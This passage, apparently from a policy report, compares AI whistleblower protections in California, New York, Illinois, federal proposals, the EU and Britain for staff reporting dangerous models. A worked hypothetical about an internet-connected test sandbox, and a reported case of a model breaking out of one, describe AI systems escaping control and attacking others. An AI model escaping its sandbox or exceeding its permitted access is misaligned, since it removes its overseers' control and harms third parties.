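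That last exclusion may most affect employees who work on chatbots. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups discussed the death of a teenager who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems had reportedly detected warning signs, and the coalition argued that no employee would have had legal protection for reporting such concerns outside the company. SB 53 would have changed little, because an employee who feared that a chatbot was encouraging vulnerable users to kill themselves would still need to find a breach of some law. In New York, a serious danger to even one person can be enough for a report to be protected.

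The definition also gives no figure for how likely the disaster must be. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model would help somebody make a virus that kills thousands. That many deaths would easily meet the threshold, but she cannot know whether a judge would call a 2 per cent risk "material". The Institute for Law & AI worries that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

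### The anonymous channel and the remedies

A covered employee can take her report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. The chapter does not define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. She cannot send a report of danger alone to the Office of Emergency Services, even though the developer must send its own incident reports there. The chapter does not protect disclosure to the public, even in an emergency.

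Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must update the person who made a report every month on their response, and brief their board every quarter on the reports and responses. The board updates make it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint.

The anonymity may offer little protection in practice. If six people have seen the results of a test and one of them reports it, the company will have few people to consider, and the statute doesn't explicitly forbid it to look for the reporter. The statute also lets an employee use the channel if she reports in good faith, but lets her sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause for her belief. Someone who sincerely misreads a test result could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if her employer identified and dismissed her.

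If she has a claim, the burden of proof shifts to the developer once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, as under Sarbanes-Oxley. She can ask a court for a temporary injunction and recover her legal fees if she wins.

Section 1107.1 also forbids developers from adopting any contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A company would break the law by asking a safety researcher to sign away that right, even if it never tried to enforce the agreement.

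The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For the smallest company that the law counts as large, $10,000 is 0.002 per cent of annual revenue. The cost of a lawsuit is more likely to deter such a company than the fine is.

### An illusion of protection or a first step

Earlier versions of SB 53 also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection late in the bill's passage. AI companies often hire contractors for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and safety evaluations. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that she is really an employee, but she would have to win that argument before the court considered her report.

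The harshest criticism of the final law is that it gives an illusion of protection. A product engineer who has heard that California protects AI whistleblowers might report a dangerous model to the Attorney General without first seeing a lawyer, as she might have done if the law didn't exist. After being fired, she could discover that she is not a covered employee, or that the $800 million in damage she feared was below the law's threshold.

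Those who see SB 53 as a first step can answer that California previously offered no protection for reporting a danger that broke no law. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls SB 53 a step in the right direction that does not go far enough, and prefers the federal bill because it protects more people for a wider range of reports. Calling SB 53 a first step seems fair for safety staff, because it gave them new rights and took none away. For everyone else, the main benefit is that developers must now follow more rules, so more of the conduct staff might report is illegal.

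Even if the law protects a researcher who reports a risk, the official who receives her report may have no power to stop the release. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks either.

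### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois protect reports of danger mainly through their general laws. New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to have no whistleblower chapter like California's. New York employees have less need for one because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects reports of danger, and it will also cover reports that a company has breached the RAISE Act's safety duties.

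Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to employees or to public health or safety. An AI developer's employee in Chicago therefore does not have to show that more than 50 people might be hurt. Any duties Illinois places on AI developers will widen what she can report as a breach of law, but the general Act may remain her most important protection.

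### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, would protect workers who report an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability". An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire the most advanced AI technology. The bill has a companion in the House, H.R.3460.

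The bill would apply to far more than AI companies, although supporters present it as a law for them. Its definition of AI includes software that learns from data, and excludes only common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors. The bill covers almost any employer engaged in commerce. It would probably protect a nurse who reported that her hospital had ignored warnings about a diagnostic program that was missing strokes.

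| | SB 53's whistleblower chapter | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it protect? | Covered employees of frontier developers | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What may they report? | A danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | AI-related breaches of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse |
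| To whom? | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered employee with power to investigate | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |
| Who must prove what? | The employee: that the report contributed. The employer: that it would have acted anyway | The same |
| What does a winner get? | An injunction, damages, legal fees | The job back, double back pay with interest, compensatory damages, legal fees |

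As under Sarbanes-Oxley, a worker who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. The bill forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, harass or blacklist workers, and it covers conditions after employment. That should help someone whose former employer warns other companies against hiring her.

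No contract could take these rights away. Even if an employee had signed an agreement to settle disputes by private arbitration, she could still take her case to the department or the court. An OpenAI employee who reports securities fraud under Dodd-Frank does not have that assurance.

An employee could easily miss the deadline for complaining to the department. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a time limit of at least three years, but in the bill's text the long time limits apply to lawsuits in federal court, which an employee can bring only after complaining to the department. The bill borrows its procedures for that complaint from an aviation safety law, which allows 90 days. Unless Congress wrote in a longer period, an employee who waited four months to see a lawyer would probably be too late.

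The borrowed procedures also let the department order her reinstatement before the case ends, as it can under Sarbanes-Oxley. She would still go without pay until its investigation found reasonable cause to believe her.

### What counts as a substantial and specific danger

The phrase comes from the federal Whistleblower Protection Act, so courts already have experience with it. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the United States Park Police, told the *Washington Post* that staff shortages were making the parks and roads around Washington less safe. The government dismissed her the next year. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the test should take account of how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In January 2011 the board that hears such cases decided that her warnings were protected and ordered the government to reinstate her.

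Chambers did not have to predict a catastrophe, which supports the claim by Sayidali and colleagues that the standard is much broader than California's. But she took about seven years to win, and few private employees could wait that long. She had also spoken to a newspaper, as federal law lets government employees do in many cases. Grassley's bill would not protect an AI researcher who did the same.

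An employee who knew that a specific model would have internet access during a specific evaluation next week could satisfy the court's test fairly easily, but a general warning like Coxon's would probably still fail it.

The bill also counts a danger as an AI violation only if there has been a failure to "appropriately respond" to it, a condition that the Whistleblower Protection Act does not contain. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) call this a double burden in their proposed amendments, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The employee would have to give evidence about both the danger and the company's response. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could hold a meeting, write a memo and argue that it had responded.

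An employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, which reduces the problem, but she often knows far less about what senior managers have done than about the fault she found. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words. That seems unlikely to weaken the bill, because the danger would still have to be substantial and specific, which already excludes vague complaints.

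### Contracts, outside testers and shares

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal proposals but identify three gaps in them. The first is that the proposals do little for someone who has not yet spoken up. The bill would stop a company enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against a protected disclosure, but an employee who does not know this may stay silent. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, as finding that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable.

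One proposal is to copy the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which bans agreements that impede whistleblowing. The SEC brought a record number of cases under that rule in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. California's SB 53 already bans such agreements for the employees it covers, so it is stronger than the federal bill on this point.

The proposals also miss unpaid outsiders. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work, which excludes an academic who tests a model without pay. It also leaves a gap for the staff of a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that a developer lets examine its models. If the evaluator dismissed a tester for reporting a danger, she could probably use the bill against the evaluator, but not against the developer, which is not her employer and could cut off her access to the model. Gitau and colleagues would protect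 anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

The remaining gap is equity, because the bill offers double back pay without saying whether that includes shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If an engineer on that pay received half of it in shares and won her case after two years without work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if the court counted only cash and $2.2 million if it also counted shares. Courts have sometimes allowed damages for lost shares, but they have also treated the amounts as speculative, especially when a company is private.

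Sayidali and colleagues would add a sentence making the clawback of an employee's equity unlawful retaliation. That would have given Kokotajlo a clear claim if OpenAI had cancelled his units because of a protected disclosure, but not if the company had cancelled them only because he refused to sign its exit papers, since refusing to sign is not a disclosure.

Gitau and colleagues propose amendments that go further than these three points. A court would presume retaliation if the employer acted within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could show otherwise. An organisation that retaliated could face a penalty of up to 1 per cent of its worldwide revenue. Workers on visas could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint was pending. The law would also protect workers who went public if earlier reports had failed, official channels were clearly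 futile, or the danger was serious and imminent. That last proposal would be the biggest departure from American practice, because private-sector whistleblower laws rarely protect statements to the press.

### The bill's path through Congress

Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Institute for Law & AI believes the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that such a law was needed. In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill, to support it.

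A year later the bill had still not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment offered the best chance of a vote because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass.

Grassley tried another route in late September and sought to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This is quicker than an ordinary vote, but any single senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains about another measure. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 does not name an objector. Earlier that month, Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, had used the same power to block a different AI bill, which would have required an emergency off switch in advanced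 models. He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

The whistleblower bill, still pending in November, will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Because half of the bill's original Senate sponsors were Democrats, the change of control need not hurt its chances. Lawmakers were still pressing for additions to the defence bill in November, so the amendment could in theory become law sooner.

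### When federal law overrides state protection

A federal AI law could also weaken the protection employees already have in California. Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, so a California employee could use both laws. Other proposals would pre-empt state law, either replacing it or stopping states from enforcing it.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would suspend for three years any state law that specifically regulates AI model development. It would also require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators.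 The draft includes its own whistleblower protections.

California's section 1102.5 would probably survive pre-emption, because it applies to every industry. But it protects reports of lawbreaking, and much of its value to AI employees comes from the duties in SB 53. If those duties disappeared, failing to do what they required would no longer break the law, and the section would protect fewer reports. The coalition letter of December 2025 warned that pre-emption would eliminate safety standards for AI.

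SB 53's whistleblower chapter is a harder case. A developer could argue that the chapter regulates AI development, because it applies only to AI developers and depends on the act's definition of catastrophic risk. California could reply that it is employment law, which states have always made. Until the courts decided, an employee who reported a danger would not know whether the chapter still protected her.

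If Congress replaced the state rules with federal duties as strict as California's, an employee could report breaches of them as violations of federal law, and Grassley's bill, if also passed, would protect her. If Congress suspended the state rules without equivalent duties, she would be worse off than today. Grassley's bill would not fully fill that gap, because its rule on lawbreaking covers only federal law. Gitau and colleagues would extend that rule to state laws on AI, but this would achieve little if Congress had suspended those laws.

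### An engineer who foresees a sandbox escape

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco maintains the system that installs software on the company's computers. She is not on the safety or security team. In June 2026 she notices that a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing models, can reach the internet through her system. The company is about to use the sandbox to test a model's hacking abilities. She thinks the model could break out and attack other companies, much as OpenAI's model did the following month.

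She tells her manager. SB 53's chapter on danger probably does not protect her, because assessing or managing safety incidents is not part of her job. A lawyer might argue that anybody who maintains such a system helps address the risk of unauthorised access, but the engineer could not count on a judge agreeing. Even a covered employee would have trouble showing that the danger was large enough. The law covers the risk of a model evading its developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack, but before the test nobody could say whether the damage would exceed $1 billion.

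Her best hope of protection in California is the company's published framework. If the company promises in it to test dangerous models only in isolated environments, she can report a breach of that promise under section 1102.5, whatever team she is on. If the framework does not mention test environments, she can rely only on untested legal theories about public nuisance and unfair competition. Her protection could therefore depend on how much detail the company chose to include.

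Grassley's bill would protect her better if it were law. Her team would not matter, nor would whether she was an employee or an independent contractor. The danger is specific, because she can name the connection, the model and the date of the test. It is probably also substantial, since the model might break into the computers of people unconnected to the company.

The difficulty is her first message, because she could hardly claim that the company had failed to respond to the danger if nobody there had noticed the connection before. Her claim would be stronger a week later if her manager had told her to ignore the problem, but by then he might already have decided she was a nuisance. If he had instead added a simple filter and gone ahead with the test, the company would say it had responded appropriately, and the case might depend on how good the filter was.

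She could avoid this problem by also reporting a security vulnerability. An opening between the sandbox and the internet might let an outsider steal the model, and the bill would protect her report of it even if the company had not failed to respond. She would have to reasonably believe that the opening posed this risk, and it might not be her main worry. A careful lawyer would still tell her to include it in her first message, just as a lawyer today might tell her to mention the shareholders.

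## Protection across all industries in the European Union and Britain

Whistleblower laws in the European Union and Britain protect people in any industry who learn of wrongdoing through their work, so an AI researcher has much the same rights as a nurse or a bank clerk. Under American law, an engineer with a safety concern needs to know which legal category it belongs in, and sometimes whether her job counts as safety work.

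The case for a general law rests partly on fairness and partly on certainty. *Raising the Floor*, a 2026 study of all 27 EU countries by the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit that defends whistleblowers, argues that separate laws for separate subjects make employers and employees learn several sets of rules. A worker may find out which set applied to her only after a court has ruled. A general law also needs no rewriting when a new industry appears. Britain passed its whistleblower law in 1998, twelve years before DeepMind existed, and DeepMind's staff can use it today.

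The disadvantage of a law covering all industries is that it doesn't address features peculiar to AI companies, such as pay in shares that nobody can sell, or dangers that no legislature has yet banned. Europe has dealt with the second problem only in places.

### Whom the Directive protects, and what they may report

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), or the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for national law. A directive is an instruction to governments, so an employee who sues a private company normally relies on the law her country passed to implement it.

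Article 4 protects people who learned of a breach through their work. It lists employees, the self-employed, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, and anyone working under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also covers former staff, and job applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. A contractor who red-teams a model for three months would qualify. The unpaid academic tester whom Grassley's bill leaves out probably would too.

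The same article covers people who help the whistleblower, and third persons connected with her, "such as colleagues or relatives", who could suffer retaliation at work. If a researcher's husband works for the same developer, the company cannot lawfully dismiss him to punish her.

To be protected under Article 6, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. Her motives are irrelevant. She can report a breach that has not happened yet if it is "very likely to occur". In California, it is still unsettled whether predictions count. She can also report conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose.

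The Directive's main restriction is in Article 2, which limits it to breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety, public health, consumer protection, privacy and the security of computer networks. An employee who worries that a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to kill themselves has better prospects of protection than in California, because she may be able to point to consumer or product-safety law and does not have to show that more than 50 people are at risk. An employee who foresees a danger that breaks no EU rule is protected only if her own country's law goes further than the Directive.

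### Managers, authorities and journalists

Companies with 50 or more workers must run an internal channel that keeps the whistleblower's identity confidential. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and another three months to give feedback. Article 10 of the Directive also lets an employee go straight to a public authority, which must respond within three months, or six in justified cases. Paul Somers, who lost his Dodd-Frank claim because he had told only his managers, could have reported first to either his employer or an authority under the Directive.

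The Directive differs most from American law on disclosures to the press. Article 15 protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority, whether or not she also told her employer, if nobody has taken appropriate action in time. She may go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. She may also do so if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

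The San Francisco engineer called a journalist after the SEC had not responded for three months. If she had reported a breach of EU law to a European authority and it had ignored her report for that long, she would usually have had this protection.

### Forbidden reprisals and the burden of proof

Article 19 forbids "any form of retaliation", including threats and attempts, and gives fifteen examples. These include dismissal, demotion, lower pay, a bad reference, damage to someone's reputation on social media, a psychiatric referral, and blacklisting based on a formal or informal agreement.

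The rule on proof is more generous to employees than Sarbanes-Oxley's, which requires an employee to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. Under Article 21, she only has to show that she made a report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds".

Article 21 also overrides non-disclosure agreements. An employee is not liable for breaking one, or for disclosing trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. She loses some of this protection if she committed a separate crime to get the information, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

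Under Article 24 of the Directive, no contract can remove or limit these rights, including an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. For a report that the Directive covers, the waiver and arbitration clauses in OpenAI's 2024 exit papers should not bind an employee in Paris or Dublin.

The Directive is vaguer about money. Countries must provide full compensation and access to interim relief, but "in accordance with national law", which leaves them much choice. They must also provide free and independent advice, and may offer financial and psychological support. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to the Directive for AI workers, mention a Belgian public institute that offers psychological help and assistance with legal costs. The Directive has no equivalent of the SEC's awards.

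### How the AI Act joined the Directive

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, applies to companies that offer AI models in Europe, even if they develop them in California. Its strictest duties for AI labs concern general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The risks include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

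Article 87 of the Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU left this provision unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The most important amendment, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed the duties for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Until those duties apply, staff who build these systems have fewer breaches to report.

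The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool on 24 November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, and officials can question anonymous senders through a secure inbox, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can all use it. The Office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to tell the sender within fourteen whether it can handle the case (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

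For more than eight months, people could use the Commission's whistleblower tool with no assurance that they would keep their jobs, because Article 87 took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Commission warned them that there was "no legal protection against retaliation by your employer for breaching non-disclosure agreements", as quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. Koch argued that existing product safety rules might already cover some concerns, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. People whose concerns those rules did not cover had to rely on the tool's encryption, and on enough colleagues having seen the same documents that the company could not guess who had sent them. A court may have to decide whether somebody who reported in July 2026 is protected from dismissal that September.

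The AI Office gained enforcement powers on the same day. It can demand a developer's documents and test its model. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it for refusing. This is an advantage over California, where officials may be unable to stop a dangerous release even after an employee has risked her job to report it.

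### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Act may not apply to some of the most dangerous work, because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market (reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws).

The engineer who noticed that a sandbox could reach the internet was worried about this kind of test. If she worked in Paris, her employer would argue that the AI Act did not yet apply to the model, so she had no breach to report. She could reply that the duties for models with systemic risk include security and risk assessment during development, and that these duties would make little sense if they began only at release. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive protects reports of risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model. She might do better to report the open connection as a breach of EU network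 security rules, which the Directive covered before the AI Act.

American employees have the same difficulty with fraud law. The EESC, an EU advisory body that visited five countries, notes in its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* that limiting protection to certain areas of EU law may create uncertainty and discourage reports.

Some countries go further than the Directive requires. France and the Netherlands also protect reports made in the public interest, according to the Government Accountability Project. Irish law, which covers the Dublin offices of OpenAI and Anthropic, protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger.

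### Twenty-seven national versions

Every EU country now has a whistleblower law, but none fully complies with the Directive, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). The Commission took several governments to court for passing their laws late, but as of April 2026 it had taken no enforcement action over what those laws contain.

The Government Accountability Project scored each country on 20 standards. The average was 14.2, with Cyprus and Romania highest at 18 and Germany lowest at 10. The group campaigns for whistleblowers and judged the design of the laws, not the outcomes of cases. Its detailed scores show that countries were better at saying who has rights than at making those rights enforceable:

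| Does national law... | Largely | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect workers who are not employees? | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Override gag clauses? | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Let a worker choose between employer and authority? | 18 | 1 | 8 |
| Provide interim relief? | 13 | 4 | 10 |
| Shift the burden of proof to the employer? | 9 | 4 | 14 |
| Restore a worker's job or status? | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| Protect reports made as part of the job? | 2 | 4 | 21 |

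The poor scores for reports made as part of the job are especially worrying for safety staff. A researcher whose work is to find dangerous abilities in models may tell her manager about one every week. In most EU countries the law protects her only if she also uses a prescribed channel, which she may not think of doing until the working relationship has already deteriorated. California's section 1102.5 protects reports made as part of the job without this requirement.

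The Directive seems partly responsible for weak national rules on the burden of proof, although Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* attributes the main weaknesses to national laws. The Government Accountability Project criticises countries that let an employer win by giving "justified reasons" for a dismissal, without proving that it had nothing to do with the report. Yet Article 21 requires only "duly justified grounds". The stricter test is in the Directive's preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but creates no rules of its own. A government that copied Article 21 word for word could therefore have ended up with the weaker rule.

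AI employees face a further uncertainty because the AI Act did not amend the Directive to add itself to its list, as some newer EU laws did, including the 2023 regulation on crypto-assets. The AI Act relies on Article 87 alone. A national law that simply copied the old list may not mention AI, and Koivula and Koch expected some countries to be slow to update theirs. An employee could argue that Article 87 binds national courts directly because it is part of a regulation, not a directive, but she would risk being the first to do so.

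### Why most staff in California cannot rely on it

Many of the people who could report a breach of the AI Act work in California. The Act covers their employer if it offers its models in Europe, but that does not bring the employees under the Directive.

According to Koivula and Koch, workers are protected only if EU law governs their working relationship, and citizenship makes no difference. Someone working in Paris under a Californian contract is protected, as is someone working outside the EU under an EU contract. A French citizen working in San Francisco on ordinary Californian terms is not. A Paris employee on a six-month posting to San Francisco would probably keep her French rights, because EU rules on employment contracts are based on the place where she normally works.

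A Californian employee can report to the AI Office, but this may be riskier for her than reporting to an American agency. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect her for telling the Office about a breach of EU law. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not cover disclosures to European officials, so her employer might sue her over any test results she attached. She would be wise to see a lawyer before using the Office's reporting tool, and to leave out anything that identifies her.

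### British law and danger to a single person

Britain left the EU before the Directive's deadline and never adopted it. British whistleblowers rely on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added their rights to the Employment Rights Act 1996. These rights cover the staff of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and people who work in the London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

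The Act protects a worker who reasonably believes that her report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include past, present or likely future danger to the health or safety of "any individual", so a report can qualify even if the company has broken no law and only one person is in danger.

Reports of lawbreaking also qualify for protection, even if the law is foreign. A DeepMind researcher could tell her manager that the company was breaching the EU's AI Act and claim protection at a London employment tribunal.

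The word "likely" could deny protection to people who worry about rare disasters. In *Kraus v Penna*, an appeal tribunal interpreted the same word, in the clause on breaches of legal duties, to mean probable, or more probable than not. A researcher who sees a 2 per cent chance that a model will help somebody make a deadly virus seems to fail that test. Her lawyer could argue that the Act requires that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be harmed, and that anyone exposed to a 2 per cent chance of death is already in danger. This seems the better reading, though a tribunal might not accept it.

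Her report must also contain facts. She could say that a model gave working instructions in four tests out of ten, but a complaint that the company is reckless would probably be too vague. Someone who gave a warning as general as Jacob Coxon's would struggle to get protection in London as well.

British law protects fewer kinds of people than the Directive does. It covers employees, agency workers and many contractors, but not volunteers. Job applicants outside the health service have no protection either, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025). British law also has no rule protecting relatives whom an employer punishes in the whistleblower's place.

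In Britain, a worker qualifies for protection most easily by telling her employer. She can also report to a body on an official list of "prescribed persons" if the matter is within that body's remit and she reasonably believes her information is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive and the Information Commissioner, but no general AI regulator, because the country has none. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, does not appear to be on the list.

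In Britain, an employee may go to a newspaper if she isn't acting for personal gain, if doing so is reasonable in the circumstances, and if she meets a further condition, such as having already told her employer much the same thing. If the failure is exceptionally serious, she need not have told anyone first. A tribunal decides afterwards whether she acted reasonably, so when she contacts the newspaper she cannot be sure that the law protects her.

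### Uncapped compensation and seven days to ask for interim relief

A British employer dismisses an employee unfairly if the main reason was her protected disclosure, however recently she joined. This is harder to prove than the American test in *Murray v. UBS*, and an employee with less than two years' service usually has to prove the reason herself. Claims over lesser reprisals, such as a demotion, are easier to prove because the employer must show why it acted, and the report need only have materially influenced the decision. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer is still liable when a manager hides the real reason for a dismissal behind an invented one.

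Compensation has no upper limit. This may be the most valuable rule in the Act for an AI researcher who has lost many unvested shares, although the tribunal would still have to value them. Ordinary unfair-dismissal awards have a cap, which the Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to remove in January 2027.

Interim relief can keep a dismissed employee on full pay until her case is decided. Under section 128 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, she must apply within seven days after her job ends. The tribunal then holds an early hearing to decide whether she has a "pretty good chance" of winning. If so, and the employer will not take her back, the tribunal orders her contract to continue until the case is decided. She receives her pay without working and generally keeps it even if she loses.

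The order also covers "any other benefit derived from the employment". A lawyer could argue that this includes health cover and the continued vesting of the employee's shares. If tribunals agreed, interim relief would protect an AI employee from several losses that American law usually deals with only at the end of a case, if at all.

But seven days is very short, even compared with the 180 days that Sarbanes-Oxley allows for a complaint. Someone who spends the first week recovering from the shock and looking for a lawyer misses the deadline. Contractors cannot apply, and neither can an employee who still has her job but has lost her project or her bonus.

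### Recent reforms and the argument over non-disclosure agreements

Recent British reforms have focused more on harassment than on technology. Since April 2026 the law has expressly treated reports of sexual harassment as a ground for whistleblower protection. The Employment Rights Act 2025 also bans agreements that stop workers from talking about harassment or discrimination, but the ban cannot take effect until ministers make regulations. Much of the debate in 2026 has been about which agreements to exempt.

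Campaigners want few exceptions to the ban, because an employer can easily press a frightened employee into "choosing" confidentiality. Employers' lawyers reply that some victims want privacy, and that companies will offer smaller settlements if they can't require silence. Both arguments have some force, but they concern mistreated employees. The ban would not help a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous.

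She has to rely on an older rule, section 43J of the 1996 Act, which makes any agreement void to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure. In London, this rule would have voided part of OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement. It would not help a former employee who gave an interview calling the company's published safety report inadequate, unless the interview met the conditions for a protected disclosure. That employee would need a general ban on non-disparagement clauses, which is easier to defend at AI companies than a ban on all non-disclosure agreements.

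### The same worry in Paris, London and San Francisco

Suppose an AI developer has offices in all three cities and plans to release a model in four weeks. An employee who tests models for biological risks finds that the new model helps untrained people with several steps in making a dangerous virus. Her manager has cancelled the remaining tests to meet the release date. She thinks there is a small chance that the release will lead to many deaths.

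In Paris, she should use the company's formal reporting channel even if she has already told her manager, because French law may not protect a remark made as part of her job. She can argue that cancelling the tests breaches the AI Act's duty to evaluate the model. If the company replies that the Act does not yet apply, she can rely on French law, which also protects reports of a threat to the public interest. She can write to the AI Office on the same day and attach the test results she needs to make her case.

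The release is four weeks away, so the employee cannot wait three months for an official reply before going to the press. To go to the press first, she would have to show reasonable grounds for believing the danger was imminent or manifest. If the company dismisses her, she can ask an employment tribunal for an urgent hearing to seek reinstatement. The Government Accountability Project notes that French courts can also order payment of a whistleblower's legal fees and living expenses.

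In London, an email to her manager is enough to start with. She should describe the results and say that people's safety is at risk. She does not have to name a law, although mentioning the AI Act would give her a second argument. Writing to the AI Office is riskier than it would be in Paris, because the Office is not a British prescribed person and she would have to meet the same stricter conditions as if she had gone to a newspaper. It would help if she had told her employer first. She has only seven days after losing her job to apply for interim relief, so she should find a lawyer before she sends the email.

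In San Francisco, she is one of the few people SB 53 was written to protect. Her job is to assess such risks, the statute lists help with biological weapons, and she fears far more than 50 deaths. She can tell her manager or the state Attorney General. If the company promised the cancelled tests in its published framework, section 1102.5 also protects her. A court could still decide that the chance of disaster was too small to be "material", and neither law would protect her if she called a journalist or reported to Brussels. If the company dismisses her, she can ask a court for an injunction, and she has no seven-day deadline for doing so.

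In San Francisco, SB 53 would probably no longer protect her for reporting the danger if she were a product engineer who had come across the same results by chance, or if she feared for one vulnerable user instead of thousands of strangers. For protection, she would then have to find a law that the company had broken. In London, neither change would remove her protection, and in Paris she could still try to rely on the public interest.

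## The companies' case for confidentiality and internal reporting

An employee who finds that a model could help people make a virus would do well to tell her manager first, whether she works in Paris, London or San Francisco. AI developers would want this too, because they prefer to hear about a problem before outsiders do and to control who learns the technical details.

Some of what AI lab employees know could do real harm outside the company. Anyone who copied a model's weights could run the model on their own computers and train away its safeguards, and the developer could not get the copy back. A precise account of how a model escaped its test environment would help an attacker until the company fixed the flaw. In a post introducing its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns, which it protects, from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids unless the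 law protects the disclosure. It cites the technology's implications for American national security.

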